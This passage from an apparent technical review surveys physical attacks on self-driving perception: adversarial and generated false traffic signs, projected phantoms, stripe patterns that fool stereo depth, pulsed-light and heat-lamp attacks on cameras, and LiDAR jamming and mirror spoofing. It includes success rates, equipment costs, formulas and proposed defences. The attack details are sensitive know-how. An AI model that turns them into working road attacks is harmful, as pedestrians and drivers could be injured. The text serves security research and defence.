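Two of the 30 combinations worked. RP2 designed on Faster R-CNN and SIB designed on YOLO v5 both hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The two figures measure slightly different things, because the original papers generally counted frames on research models, while Wang and colleagues counted whole approaches by real cars. The published rates also did not reliably indicate which attacks would work. RP2 had the lowest published rate but succeeded against C2, while FTE had by far the highest and failed in every test.

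Nobody outside the company knows why C2 was vulnerable. Wang and colleagues suggest that its maker may have tuned the system to avoid false alarms, which would make real signs easier to hide, or may be using an older model. They reported the results to the makers.

Three runs per combination is very few. An attack that worked on half of all approaches would still fail all three runs one time in eight. Probably not many of the 28 failed combinations were that effective, but one or two could have been. The tests were also limited to hiding attacks in daylight at one very low speed.

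Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the US in 2023. This estimate is generous because they counted all US sales of the five named brands, including the one they did not test, and assumed that each brand uses the same system in every model.

Tests on production cars are still not routine. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) reports physical tests of an attack that places a pattern around a sign's edge. The tests were run on four research models, using signs printed on A4 paper, and some of the photographs were taken from half a metre away.

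### Signs that stay in memory

Wang and colleagues found one likely reason for the low success rate. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past where it had been. C2, C3 and C4 behaved every time as if the sign were still there. An ordinary tracker would have dropped the sign within seconds, but these cars kept it in memory until they had passed its position. The researchers call this behavior spatial memorization, and C1 did not show it.

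Memory of this kind makes hiding attacks harder and appearing attacks easier, because a single detection anywhere on the approach can be enough for the car to store a sign, real or false. Suppose an attack never works in the first half of the approach and always works in the second, so its average success rate is 50%. A hiding attack with that record always fails because the car stores the real sign in the first half, while an appearing attack always succeeds because the car stores the false sign in the second.

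The paper turns this into two formulas. Let d be the distance at which the camera would normally start to detect the sign, v the car's speed, and t the time the system needs to store a sign. The approach then contains m = d / (v × t) detection moments. If the attack works with probability f at each moment, and the moments are independent, then:

hiding succeeds overall with probability f^m

a false sign succeeds overall with probability 1 − (1 − f)^m

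In practice f changes with distance. Wang and colleagues therefore divide the approach into n equal stretches, measure the success rate fᵢ in each, and combine them:

SysHA = f₁^(m/n) × f₂^(m/n) × … × fₙ^(m/n)

SysAA = 1 − (1 − f₁)^(m/n) × (1 − f₂)^(m/n) × … × (1 − fₙ)^(m/n)

SysHA is the whole-system success rate for a hiding attack, and SysAA is the rate for an appearing attack.

With ten detection moments per approach, a hiding attack must work at all ten, so one that works 90% of the time at each moment succeeds on 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of approaches. A false sign has to work only once, so even one that works 10% of the time at each moment succeeds on 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, of approaches.

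These figures depend on the moments being independent, which they probably are not, because the same printed pattern faces the same camera in the same light throughout an approach. If all ten moments in an approach had the same outcome, the hiding attack would succeed on 90% of approaches and the false sign on 10%.

Reality is probably somewhere in between. Suppose that a hiding attack has a 99% chance of working at each moment on four approaches out of five, and a 54% chance on the fifth, perhaps because of glare. The average is still 90%, but the attack now succeeds on about 72% of approaches instead of 35%. A false sign with a 1% chance at each moment on four approaches and a 46% chance on the fifth succeeds on about 28% of approaches instead of 65%. Correlation of this kind makes hiding attacks more likely to succeed and appearing attacks less likely to.

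Results from repeated trials in the road tests appear strongly correlated. Every combination in the four-car test worked either in all three trials or in none, and Harman's successful signs worked on almost every lap. An attack's success seems to depend more on how well the pattern matches the car than on chance differences between frames.

Wang and colleagues also applied their formulas to the three hiding attacks. They printed the patterns and measured, at each distance, how often the detector that each attack was designed for missed the stop sign:

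| Distance to sign | RP2 on YOLO v2 | SIB on YOLO v3 | FTE on YOLO v5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| Average per frame | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| Whole approach (SysHA) | 6.6% | 45.1% | 5.2% |

A low success rate in one distance range is enough to make an attack fail, such as 5 to 10 metres for RP2 or 15 to 20 metres for FTE. RP2's near-perfect rates beyond 20 metres may have little to do with the stickers, since YOLO v2 also missed unaltered signs at that range in the 2023 tests. When the three attacks were transferred to six other detectors, their success rates averaged 39.1% per frame and 12.6% per approach.

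Zhao's appearing attack showed the opposite pattern. On the detector it was designed for, it worked in about a third as many frames as the same paper's hiding attack, yet its whole-approach rate was 87.6%. It reached 64.2% as a transfer attack.

The whole-approach rates are calculated and depend heavily on t, which nobody has measured. The shortest display Wang and colleagues tried was one second, so the cars may need much less time than that. They averaged the rates over values of t from 0.05 seconds to 1 second. For an attack that works 90% of the time at each moment over 30 metres at 30 mph, the formula gives a whole-approach rate of 79% if t is 1 second and less than 1% if t is 0.05 seconds.

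With t at one second, the same attack would succeed on 79% of approaches at 30 mph but only 24% at 5 mph, because the slower car has six times as long to detect the sign. If the formula is roughly right, hiding attacks were harder in the car-park tests than they would be on a normal road, and 6.67% may be too low for real driving speeds.

Memory cannot fully explain the low success rate either. C1 had no memory and still resisted every attack, so its detector must have detected the signs despite the patterns. C2, which did have memory, was the only car to miss a sign.

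An attack that changes one speed limit into another, as McAfee's did, has to work only in the last stretch before the sign if the car replaces earlier readings with later ones. If the car keeps its first reading, the attack has to work when the car first reads the sign. Wang and colleagues did not test which reading the cars keep.

### False signs that look like adverts

If appearing attacks are easier, an attacker might prefer adding a sign to hiding one, but other people would see the added sign. *Rogue Signs* (2018) proposed altering harmless signs and adverts so that a classifier would label them as traffic signs, and reported success rates above 95% in drive-by tests.

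Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of attack on production cars in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. Their method, DiffSign, uses a model that generates images from text descriptions. It adjusts the image until a detector identifies it as the chosen sign, and it penalises features that would let a person recognise the sign, such as the word "STOP". The result resembles street art or a logo, which an attacker could put on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van.

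Ma and colleagues drove two production cars past their pictures on a sunny afternoon, ten times for each arrangement. The cars displayed a 5 km/h limit or a "children crossing" sign in 97% of runs. Between runs, the researchers moved each car away and cleared its memory so that one success could not affect the next run. In separate outdoor tests on research models, the false stop sign fooled the models in 85.4% of frames on sunny days and 47.8% at night.

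Ma and colleagues also asked 121 people about the pictures. Only 21% thought that a DiffSign picture contained a real stop sign, compared with 90% for an actual stop sign. But only 41% thought the picture was something they might see in daily life, so many people would still find it odd. When the researchers removed the lettering from the generated signs, 19% of people still recognised a stop sign, while the detector did so in 82% of images. This suggests that detectors depend more on shape and colour than people do.

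The 97% and the 6.67% come from different cars, attacks and sign types, so the gap between them does not measure how much easier appearing attacks are, although it is in the direction that spatial memorization predicts. Ma and colleagues showed that the cars displayed the false sign, but not that they slowed down. The emergency stops they report, in all ten runs, happened in a simulator. They tested two cars and two sign types on the road, and they say they do not understand why the pictures transfer so well. The patch defences they tried either let many of the pictures through or stopped the detector from finding real signs.

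### Why not just remove the sign?

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) questions whether anyone would bother with such attacks. A vandal who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle, in any light and against every detector. Signs also blow down, and some junctions lack a sign they should have. Carmakers therefore have to build cars that can handle a missing stop sign, which also makes the cars safer when an attacker hides one.

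One reply is that a subtle change lasts longer, though RP2's stickers were not subtle. People notice a fallen sign and report it, but a piece of tape could stay in place for weeks. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* accepts that a less visible attack can give the attacker more deniability and more time before detection. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) makes the same point about time, but neither paper treats low visibility as a requirement for every attacker.

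A second reply is that an altered sign affects only machines. Human drivers still stop at it, so nothing seems wrong until a car drives through. This would appeal to someone who wants to harm the users of one make of car, or to discredit its maker. *SLAP* (2020) considers an attacker targeting a particular vehicle. A permanent sticker does not suit that attacker, because it affects every vulnerable car that passes and soon arouses suspicion. The paper proposes using a projector instead that the attacker can switch on for one car.

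The third reply is that a pattern that works on one car should work on every car with the same system, and an attacker can print any number of copies. The consistent results on C2 and on Harman's track support this. But the attacker first has to find a pattern that works, and 28 of the 30 combinations in the four-car test did not. The attacker would probably have to buy or rent the target model and test patterns on it, as McAfee did, whereas removing a sign needs no testing.

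The objection is therefore strong for hiding attacks on stop signs. Few attackers would have reason to prefer an unreliable method that affects some cars over a reliable one that affects all of them.

This argument is weaker for false signs, where the simple alternative is to put up a copy of a real sign or wear one of the speed-limit T-shirts that many shops sell. A driver who sees a copied sign may well realise why the car is slowing down, and other people can report the sign. If the car slows for a picture that looks like an advert, neither its driver nor the driver behind has that clue.

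All these attacks try to change which sign the car detects, unlike attacks that put written commands on signs to target driving models that can read text.

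## Projected images, pulsed light and striped patterns aimed at cameras

Attackers can use light, heat or plain stripes to exploit the way a camera forms an image or estimates distance, often without optimising the attack against a neural network. Researchers have tested such attacks on cameras and detectors alone, on research driving software, and on production cars. Only the tests on production cars show how a car on sale would respond, and the clearest example dates from 2020.

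### Phantoms on the road

In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) studied "phantoms", which are depthless pictures, projected or shown on a screen, that an advanced driver-assistance system (ADAS) treats as real objects. They tested a Tesla Model X with two generations of Tesla's driving computer, and the Mobileye 630, which warns the driver but does not control the car. Tesla's Autopilot braked for a pedestrian projected onto the road, and the Mobileye device issued a false notification when shown a projected road sign. The January 2020 version of the paper also reports that phantoms could make a car steer into the oncoming lane.

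Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021), in *Demo*, describe a test that simulated a hacked digital billboard. They added a stop sign to about half a second of a McDonald's advert and played it on a television on a campus road. A Tesla driving on Autopilot stopped in the middle of the road.

Reports differ on how briefly a phantom can appear and still fool a driver-assistance system. On their project website, Nassi and colleagues give 125 milliseconds for the Tesla. Vumetric's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* (2020) gives 0.42 seconds for reliably fooling the Tesla and an eighth of a second (125 milliseconds) for the Mobileye device, so the website's figure may be the one for the Mobileye device. The difference matters for defence because a tracker that requires six steady detections could start a track for the longer phantom but not the shorter one. At 30 frames a second, 0.42 seconds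 is about 13 frames, and 125 milliseconds is fewer than four.

The Model X also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which cannot detect a projected pedestrian. Nassi and colleagues believe that Tesla had a "better safe than sorry" policy, so the car braked for what the camera detected even if no other sensor did. Uber made the opposite choice when it built a delay before emergency braking into the Tempe car.

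The researchers kept Tesla and Mobileye informed by email for several months, but their project website includes no reply from either company. On the site, they argue that phantoms are not a bug a simple patch could fix, because the detectors never learned to tell real objects from pictures of them.

Their proposed check, GhostBusters, needs only the camera. Four small neural networks each assess one property of a detected object, and the system combines the results:

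- Light: whether the object reflects light as a real one would.
- Context: whether it belongs where it appears, which a stop sign in the corner of an advert does not.
- Surface: whether it has the right texture, or whether asphalt or leaves show through it.
- Depth: whether it has the three-dimensional shape of a real object.

In tests, the check caught 99.4% of phantoms without rejecting any real objects. A car needs a check that very rarely rejects real objects, because ignoring a real pedestrian is worse than stopping for a phantom. If the check rejected none of 1,000 real objects in a test, its true rate of wrong rejections could still be as high as about 0.3%. A car in a city can pass 1,000 objects in a day, so at that rate the check could wrongly reject about three of them.

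These results come from older hardware, so they do not show how current cars would respond. Tesla's FSD now relies on cameras alone, so it has no radar to check whether a phantom is a real object, although newer networks may be better at recognising phantoms. Ma and colleagues showed with their sign-like artwork that flat pictures can still deceive some more recent cars.

### Stripes that change an obstacle's distance

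A stereo camera is a pair of cameras mounted side by side. Its software finds the same point in both images and measures the disparity, which is the difference in the point's horizontal position, in pixels. A nearby point has a larger disparity than a distant one, just as a finger held close to your face jumps further when you close one eye and then the other. The distance follows from the geometry:

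distance = focal length × baseline ÷ disparity

The focal length is in pixels, and the baseline is the gap between the two cameras. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a baseline of 0.12 metres, the distance in metres is 120 divided by the disparity. A parked van 12 metres away has a disparity of 10 pixels.

To find that disparity, the software takes a small patch of the left image and compares it with patches along the same row of the right image. On most surfaces one position matches best. But if the van's rear doors have stripes that repeat every 5 pixels in the image, the patch matches just as well one or two stripes along:

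| Disparity of the match | Calculated distance |
|---|---|
| 5 pixels | 24 m |
| 10 pixels (correct) | 12 m |
| 15 pixels | 8 m |
| 20 pixels | 6 m |

*DepthVanish* (2025) states the problem as C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns), where C is the mismatch at pixel x for disparity d, s is the stripe spacing in pixels, and n is any whole number.

The ambiguity remains as the vehicle gets closer. At 6 metres, the van's true disparity is 20 pixels and the stripes are 10 pixels apart, so the nearest false matches have disparities of 10 and 30 pixels. These correspond to distances of 12 and 4 metres, still twice and two-thirds of the true distance.

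If the matches are equally good, small errors decide which one the software picks. Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, trace the vulnerability to the way stereo cameras sample pixels and calibrate their images. As a simplified example of how sampling could favour the wrong match, suppose the true disparity is 10.4 pixels and the stripes repeat every 4.6 pixels. The correct match falls between two pixels, so software that compares only whole-pixel positions gives it an imperfect score. One false match falls at exactly 15 pixels and scores perfectly. The software then calculates a distance of 8 metres for an object that is 11.5 metres away.

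Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that simple repeating patterns gave them fine control over the estimated distance. They tested two widely used matching algorithms (BM and SGBM), three neural networks (PSMNet, MoCha-Stereo and UniMatch), a model that combines stereo images with LiDAR, and two commercial stereo cameras, the ZED2 and Intel's RealSense D435. On the ZED2, they could make obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. Shifts that large probably involve distant obstacles, where each pixel of error changes the estimate more. In the example camera, losing one pixel of disparity increases an estimate of 6 metres to 6.3, but one of 24 metres to 30.

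*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) describes an attack that projects a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, making part of it appear closer. In a real driving test, an attack lasting half a second triggered emergency braking in a widely used autonomous driving framework. The attack was also feasible at up to 40 km/h in CARLA, a driving simulator.

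The braking test shows that a false distance can pass through the later stages of a driving system, but not that a production car would brake, since a carmaker's software might smooth the distance over a longer period or wait for a matching radar reading. The test did not cover the opposite error, in which an obstacle appears too far away. That error could be more dangerous because the car might brake too late.

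Among earlier attacks on stereo cameras, *DoubleStar* (2021) used strong lights to produce beams and lens flare in both images. The software matched these as if they were one object and calculated a false obstacle nearby. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-Scale* (Zhao, Huai and colleagues, 2026) optimised a texture for a whole vehicle so that the vehicle would blend into the background in the depth estimate.

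*DepthVanish* also found that the simplest version of the stripe attack, a patch with a plain repeating pattern, barely changed the distance estimate, which was 7.1 metres for a true distance of 7. Bhupathiraju and colleagues, by contrast, found that a small pattern in the right place was enough. The two results are compatible if success depends on matching the pattern to the camera and the scene, which would make the attack harder to carry out on an unfamiliar car.

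Fences and other regular structures can cause the same error with no attacker present, so Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, describes it as a safety problem as well as a security one. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to fix it even if they consider an attack unlikely.

Existing defences did not stop the attack, so the team proposed one that uses the similarity scores from the matching step. An ordinary surface should produce one clear best match, while stripes produce several nearly equal ones. The software can detect this and suppress the wrong distance. For neural networks, the team changed how the models respond to repeating patterns. A car would still need a way to handle a surface whose distance remains ambiguous, because discarding the measurement could make a striped obstacle disappear from its depth map.

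### Pulsed light and high-dynamic-range cameras

Many cameras read out an image row by row, so a rapidly flickering light affects some rows more than others. Gupta and Passerone describe GhostStripe, an attack that uses this effect to put stripes across a traffic sign in the camera's image. The flicker is too fast for people to notice.

Many high-dynamic-range (HDR) cameras capture both a dark road and bright headlights by taking several exposures of different lengths in quick succession and merging them. This relies on the light staying the same between exposures, which is another timing-related weakness that Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) exploited in *Lights, Camera, Attack*.

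For example, suppose part of a scene gives the sensor 10 units of light per millisecond. A 1-millisecond exposure collects 10 units and a 16-millisecond exposure collects 160, so both give the same brightness. If a pulse of light adds 400 units during the long exposure only, that exposure gives 35 units per millisecond while the short one still gives 10. The camera has to merge these contradictory measurements, and depending on its software, the resulting image may be darker, brighter or lower in contrast. The attacker does not need to know how the camera merges exposures or synchronise exactly with it.

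Domeke and colleagues tested pulsed light on eight camera platforms. Compared with a continuous light of similar measured brightness, the pulses made 50% of frames from an iPhone 16 Pro and 33.7% from a Wyze security camera at least 80% darker. Other cameras mostly produced brighter images or lost contrast in places. The continuous light is a useful control, but comparing against it makes the darkening look larger. On the Wyze camera, median brightness was 68.2 under continuous light, 11.2 with no added light and 9.0 under attack, so the attack made an already dark scene slightly darker.

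The pulses triggered the Wyze camera's low-visibility response, such as switching on its spotlight, in all ten trials, while continuous light and random flashing never did. However, more than a quarter of frames from a camera running without HDR also darkened by at least half, so HDR's merging of exposures is not the only cause of disruption.

The driving test used a comma 3X, a device that runs the open-source driver-assistance software OpenPilot. The car was parked, with the light 3 metres directly in front of the camera. OpenPilot normally displayed a green path on a clear road and a red one when an object blocked the way, but under attack it displayed neither. The part of the image showing a traffic cone darkened by at least half in 23% of frames, and the cone's contrast with the background fell by up to 90.8%. A pedestrian and a speed-limit sign instead appeared brighter, with glare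 around them.

Domeke and colleagues observed only the camera images and the display, so they do not claim that detection, planning or control failed. The geometry also favoured the attacker. In simulation, the effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres and was small in daylight. A car at 50 km/h covers 10 metres in 0.7 seconds, so a roadside lamp would have little time to work. A lamp on the vehicle ahead could stay in range for longer in slow traffic.

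As a defence, the researchers checked each exposure before merging and discarded any whose brightness was inconsistent with the reference. In 756 simulated night-time cases, the check caught the corrupted exposure every time and rejected no clean ones. The median error in the image's brightness fell from 60.5% to 12.6%. In every case, there were three exposures and only the longest was corrupted. The prototype added 109 milliseconds per image, more than three times the interval between frames at 30 frames a second, so a car would need a much faster version.

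### Heat and thermal cameras

Thermal cameras detect infrared radiation from warm objects, which makes them useful for finding pedestrians at night or in fog. Companies including Zoox and Nuro have put them on driverless vehicles. Earlier attacks mostly relied on a person wearing or carrying something. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026), a survey, cites boards of small bulbs that reduced a detector's average precision for pedestrians by 34.5%, and clothing with hot and cold patches. In *The Heat is On*, presented at the NDSS security conference, Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues (2026) instead used a heat lamp whose radiation people cannot see to attack the way the camera processes its image.

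Their most effective hiding attack exploits contrast adjustment. A thermal camera has to compress thousands of temperature levels into 256 shades. In some scenes its usual method behaves like a simple linear scale:

shade = α × (pixel − coldest) ÷ (hottest − coldest) × 255

The constant α depends on the camera. Suppose the coldest pixel reads 6,000, a pedestrian 7,250 and the hottest pixel 7,500. With α set to 1 for simplicity, the pedestrian gets a shade of 212, close to white. If a lamp raises the hottest reading to 16,000, the pedestrian's shade falls to 32 and they almost disappear, although their temperature has not changed. The lamp can be anywhere in the image because the scale applies to every pixel. The researchers measured drops of up to 91% in the laboratory.

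One attack makes false objects appear by exploiting a thermal camera's recalibration, which estimates a correction for each pixel every few minutes. If a hot object is in view during calibration, the camera may keep correcting for it after it has gone, leaving an afterimage until the next calibration. Detectors can mistake the afterimage of a person-shaped heat source for a pedestrian. Heat can also reflect inside the lens and produce a false shape on the opposite side of the image.

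The researchers mounted three thermal cameras on a car, drove at 40 km/h, and ran three object detectors on the recorded images:

| Camera | Real pedestrian missed | False pedestrian detected |
|---|---|---|
| FLIR Boson | 100% | at least 55.1% |
| InfiRay T2S | 93–100% | at least 91.8% |
| XK-C130 | 43–78% | at least 83.6% |

These rates are per image rather than per drive, and no driving software reacted to the detections. The test conditions also favoured the attacker. In outdoor tests, the team configured the Boson to make its contrast adjustment linear, as it is in very varied scenes. They estimate that this would happen naturally in 19% to 32% of images in a large driving dataset, depending on the camera's settings. To create the afterimages, they put the heat source between half a metre and 3 metres from the camera, which might be possible at a traffic light but not beside a fast road.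 The lens reflections were even less practical, and the team tested them in motion only at 2.5 km/h.

Adding an ordinary camera did not reliably solve the problem. The researchers tested two models that combine thermal and visible images, adding simulated lens reflections only to the thermal images. The models detected false pedestrians in up to 98% of images. One of them is designed to give thermal data priority, on the assumption that an ordinary camera captures little in the dark, so the false shape outweighed the empty road in the visible image. LiDAR could add another check, though fog and rain reduce its range and accuracy.

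The proposed defences change how the camera processes images. Ignoring sudden spikes of heat when setting the contrast raised one detector's success rate to between 96.3% and 100% for a pedestrian standing beside the lamp. To prevent afterimages, the camera stops updating a pixel's correction if it has risen continuously for too long. The defence against reflections dims the area opposite any very hot object. It removed all the false shapes in the tests, but it could also dim a real pedestrian standing opposite a hot exhaust pipe.

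## Lasers that hide obstacles from LiDAR, and whether a second sensor helps

A projected pedestrian or a striped van door can deceive a camera because the car has to work out distance from flat images. LiDAR measures distance directly with its own laser light, so researchers often propose it as a check on cameras, but its receiver also responds to light from other lasers.

### How outside light changes a distance

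A LiDAR calculates distance from the delay between firing an infrared pulse and receiving its reflection:

distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2

Dividing by two accounts for the light travelling out and back. If the reflection arrives after 200 nanoseconds, the object is 300,000,000 × 0.0000002 ÷ 2 = 30 metres away.

An attacker who shines a pulse into the receiver 100 nanoseconds after the LiDAR fires creates a point at 15 metres, even if nothing is there. In an appearing attack, the attacker creates enough of these points to look like a car or a wall. The timing has to be precise, because an error of 10 nanoseconds moves a point by 1.5 metres. An attacker who records the LiDAR's pulse and sends it back can only create points behind the attacking device, because the copy arrives too late to appear any closer to the car. To place a point closer than that, the attacker has to predict when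 the next pulse will fire. Many newer LiDARs vary their firing times at random, which makes that practically impossible.

A hiding attack needs less precision. The attacker floods the receiver with pulses stronger than the real reflections, so the LiDAR records random distances. A pedestrian's points scatter across the scene, and the detector no longer finds a person-shaped cluster. Randomizing the LiDAR's firing times does not prevent this jamming, because the attacker does not need to produce any particular false distance.

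### Why pulse fingerprinting did not fully protect

Some newer LiDARs mark their own pulses so that they can reject pulses from other sources. Manufacturers introduced this feature, called pulse fingerprinting, to stop LiDARs on nearby cars from interfering with each other, and they do not publish the details. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (NDSS security conference, 2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues found that two production LiDARs fire a pair of pulses for each measurement and keep changing the gap between them. The sensor presumably accepts a reflection only if the gap between its pulses matches the one it sent.

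The sensor has to tolerate small timing errors, so a dense stream of attack pulses can match the gap by chance. Sato and colleagues model the probability as:

chance of a match = tolerance ÷ spacing of the attack pulses, up to a maximum of 1

The LiDAR accepts a false pulse in about one measurement in five if the tolerance is a fifth of the spacing, and in every measurement if the spacing is no longer than the tolerance.

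A laser that fires this fast overheats and loses power, so its pulses become weaker than the real reflections. Because of this, an earlier jamming attack removed at most about 20% of the points on two LiDARs with fingerprinting. Sato and colleagues adapted the attack to fire rapidly only while the LiDAR was scanning the object they wanted to hide, which let the laser cool in between. In stationary tests, the adapted attack removed 96% of the points in the target area on one LiDAR and 100% on the other. Even the earlier attack defeated a third LiDAR, which had a more lenient check.

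Manufacturers could use a more complex fingerprint, but extra pulses add to the laser light that reaches people's eyes. If the laser's total power is fixed, using more of it for authentication would also shorten the sensor's range. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) describes a prototype chip that marks pulses by strength as well as timing. The chip has a range of up to 120 metres and protected 73% of the point cloud under attack. Its usefulness depends on where the other 27% of the points are. Sato and colleagues found that an attacker apparently has to remove at least 95% of a pedestrian's points to hide the pedestrian completely, so losing points evenly across the cloud might do little harm, but a pedestrian could disappear if the lost points were all in one block.

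### Tests on a moving car

In earlier physical tests, the target moved at 5 km/h at most and the attacker was no more than 15 metres away. Sato and colleagues built a system to test whether the attacks would work at normal road speeds. An infrared camera finds and tracks the LiDAR by the laser light it must emit. A motor keeps the device pointed at the LiDAR, because a one-degree aiming error misses by about 1.7 metres at 100 metres. The device sends false pulses in a beam wide enough to allow for small aiming errors. The system cost about $2,300, excluding roughly $11,000 of laboratory equipment and a laptop.

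The high-speed trials tested sensing only. On a private road, a person drove a car with a LiDAR on its roof towards a pedestrian, who stood two metres outside the lane for safety. The attack device was at the roadside, 10 metres from the pedestrian, and started attacking from about 110 metres away. The researchers made four runs at each of six speeds, from 10 to 60 km/h, and measured how often a detector missed the pedestrian. They used the earlier jamming attack on a Livox Horizon and the adapted one on a Hesai AT128, which has fingerprinting. At 60 km/h, the results were:

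| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon: missed without attack | Horizon: attack success | AT128: missed without attack | AT128: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

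The Horizon results are strong evidence that the attack can work at speed. A car at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to brake, and the attack hid the pedestrian almost continuously until the car was that close. The attack was no less effective at higher speeds. However, the samples are small. If the LiDAR completed ten scans a second, as many do, four runs at 60 km/h would produce about 24 scans per distance band, so a 96% success rate could mean that the detector found the pedestrian in one scan.

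The AT128 results are harder to interpret because the detector often missed the pedestrian even without an attack. If the success rates count every miss, the attack made no difference at 20 to 30 metres. Its effect is clear only at longer distances. A car at 60 km/h that is 40 metres from a pedestrian still has 1.2 seconds before it must start braking, so an attack that weakens at that distance may not cause a collision. Sato and colleagues attribute the weakening mainly to their device, which sometimes failed to pick up the LiDAR's light, and expect better equipment to fix this.

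### The slower trial with driving software

A separate closed-loop test used a small vehicle controlled by Autoware, a widely used open-source driving system. Its LiDAR was an older one with a predictable scan pattern. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres before an inflatable car. Under the hiding attack, it hit the inflatable car at up to 5 km/h. Under the appearing attack, it stopped for a false wall from a speed of up to 15 km/h and remained stationary while the attack continued.

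The low speed made the hiding attack harder in one respect, because a vehicle braking at 7 m/s² from 5 km/h stops within about 14 centimetres, so even a very late detection could have prevented the collision. But Sato and colleagues do not give a success rate for these trials, and no trial combined high speed, pulse fingerprinting and control by driving software. The vehicle's obstacle detection relied on LiDAR, so the test does not show whether a camera would have prevented the crash.

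Before publishing, the team informed companies that use LiDAR in highly automated cars. Those companies may have protections that Autoware lacks.

### Detecting a jammed scan

Sato and colleagues suggest detecting jamming by its disorder. Neighbouring points on a real surface usually have similar distances, while jamming makes them random. Entropy is a standard measure of disorder:

H = −Σ pᵢ × log₂ pᵢ

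Here, pᵢ is the share of points that fall into distance band i. Suppose the software sorts the points in a small patch of the scan into eight bands. If the patch shows a wall, nearly all the points fall into one band and H is close to 0, but H rises to 3 if jamming spreads the points evenly across all eight bands.

The team proposed this method but did not test it. Hedges and heavy spray also produce scattered points, so the threshold would need to be set carefully. Detecting the attack also does not reveal the hidden pedestrian. According to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026), the false points are statistically indistinguishable from real ones in the point cloud, so software cannot simply delete them. The paper instead tries to rebuild the scene from the full waveform, which records how the light reaching the receiver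 varies over time.

### Mirrors

A fingerprint cannot protect a LiDAR from its own pulses. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, used ordinary mirrors to redirect them. If a pulse bounces off a mirror, hits a wall and returns the same way, the LiDAR calculates the distance as though the light had travelled in a straight line:

recorded distance = distance to mirror + distance from mirror to wall

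If a mirror 6 metres from the LiDAR reflects its pulse onto a wall 5 metres from the mirror, the LiDAR records a surface 11 metres away, behind the mirror. The returning pulse carries the correct fingerprint because the LiDAR sent it.

The team tested this appearing attack on a car that Autoware was driving at 8 km/h. With the largest set of mirrors, which cost about $60, the detector labelled the reflection a car with 74% confidence. With the smallest set it labelled the reflection "unknown", but the software still treated it as an obstacle. The car stopped whenever the attack succeeded. At one mirror angle, the false object appeared only when the car was a few metres away, so it braked abruptly. In simulation, a following vehicle then hit the car.

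Mirrors can also deflect LiDAR pulses away from a real object. In a test with a stationary car and a traffic cone 4 metres away, a mirror in front of the cone removed the cone from the point cloud at every angle tested, and Autoware marked the space as free. The mirror had to cover the whole cone, so it was itself an obstacle that the LiDAR could not detect. An ordinary camera might well detect the mirror.

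Yahia and colleagues also tried a thermal camera. It showed the mirror as a cool rectangle against the warmer road, and nothing unusual where the LiDAR had placed the false car. Relying on this check alone could be risky, since a real box or parked car may also be close to the temperature of the road. *MirrorGuard* (2026) instead uses software to remove the false points that mirrors produce.

### What fusion does when sensors disagree

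Late fusion compares finished detections, so it needs a rule for objects that only one sensor reports. Suppose a camera and a LiDAR each miss a real object in 10% of frames and each report a false one in 1%, and their errors are independent. The rule determines which error becomes more common. The last row adds a radar with the same error rates:

| Accept an object if reported by | Real object missed | False object accepted | Real object missed when an attack hides it from LiDAR | False object accepted when an attack adds it to LiDAR |
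|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either sensor | 1% | 2% | 10% | 100% |
| Both sensors | 19% | 0.01% | 100% | 1% |
| Two of three sensors | 2.8% | 0.03% | 19% | 2% |

If detection by one sensor is enough to trigger braking, an attacker can stop the car by deceiving any one of them. The Tesla that braked for a projected pedestrian may have followed this rule. If both sensors must agree, an attacker can hide an object by deceiving either one. Requiring two of three sensors to agree protects against both attacks, although real errors are less independent than the table assumes, because darkness, fog or an unusual object can affect several sensors at once.

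The outcome also depends on how the car treats a sensor that reports no object. A jammed LiDAR has no usable data for part of the scene, and a well-designed system could rely on the camera there instead. The mirror attack is more deceptive because the LiDAR reports a clear road.

Early fusion, which merges the data first, has no such rule. The neural network's training determines how much each sensor counts. Many recent systems use an intermediate design, which processes each sensor's data separately, then merges the results before detecting objects.

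Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five camera-radar models, most of them of this intermediate type, on recorded data. They disturbed one sensor at a time. Strong motion blur in the camera images reduced the mean average precision (a standard accuracy score) of the two object-detection models by about 25%. In one of the distance-estimation models, the average error grew fivefold. Removing 70% of the radar points reduced the detection models' scores by only about 3%.

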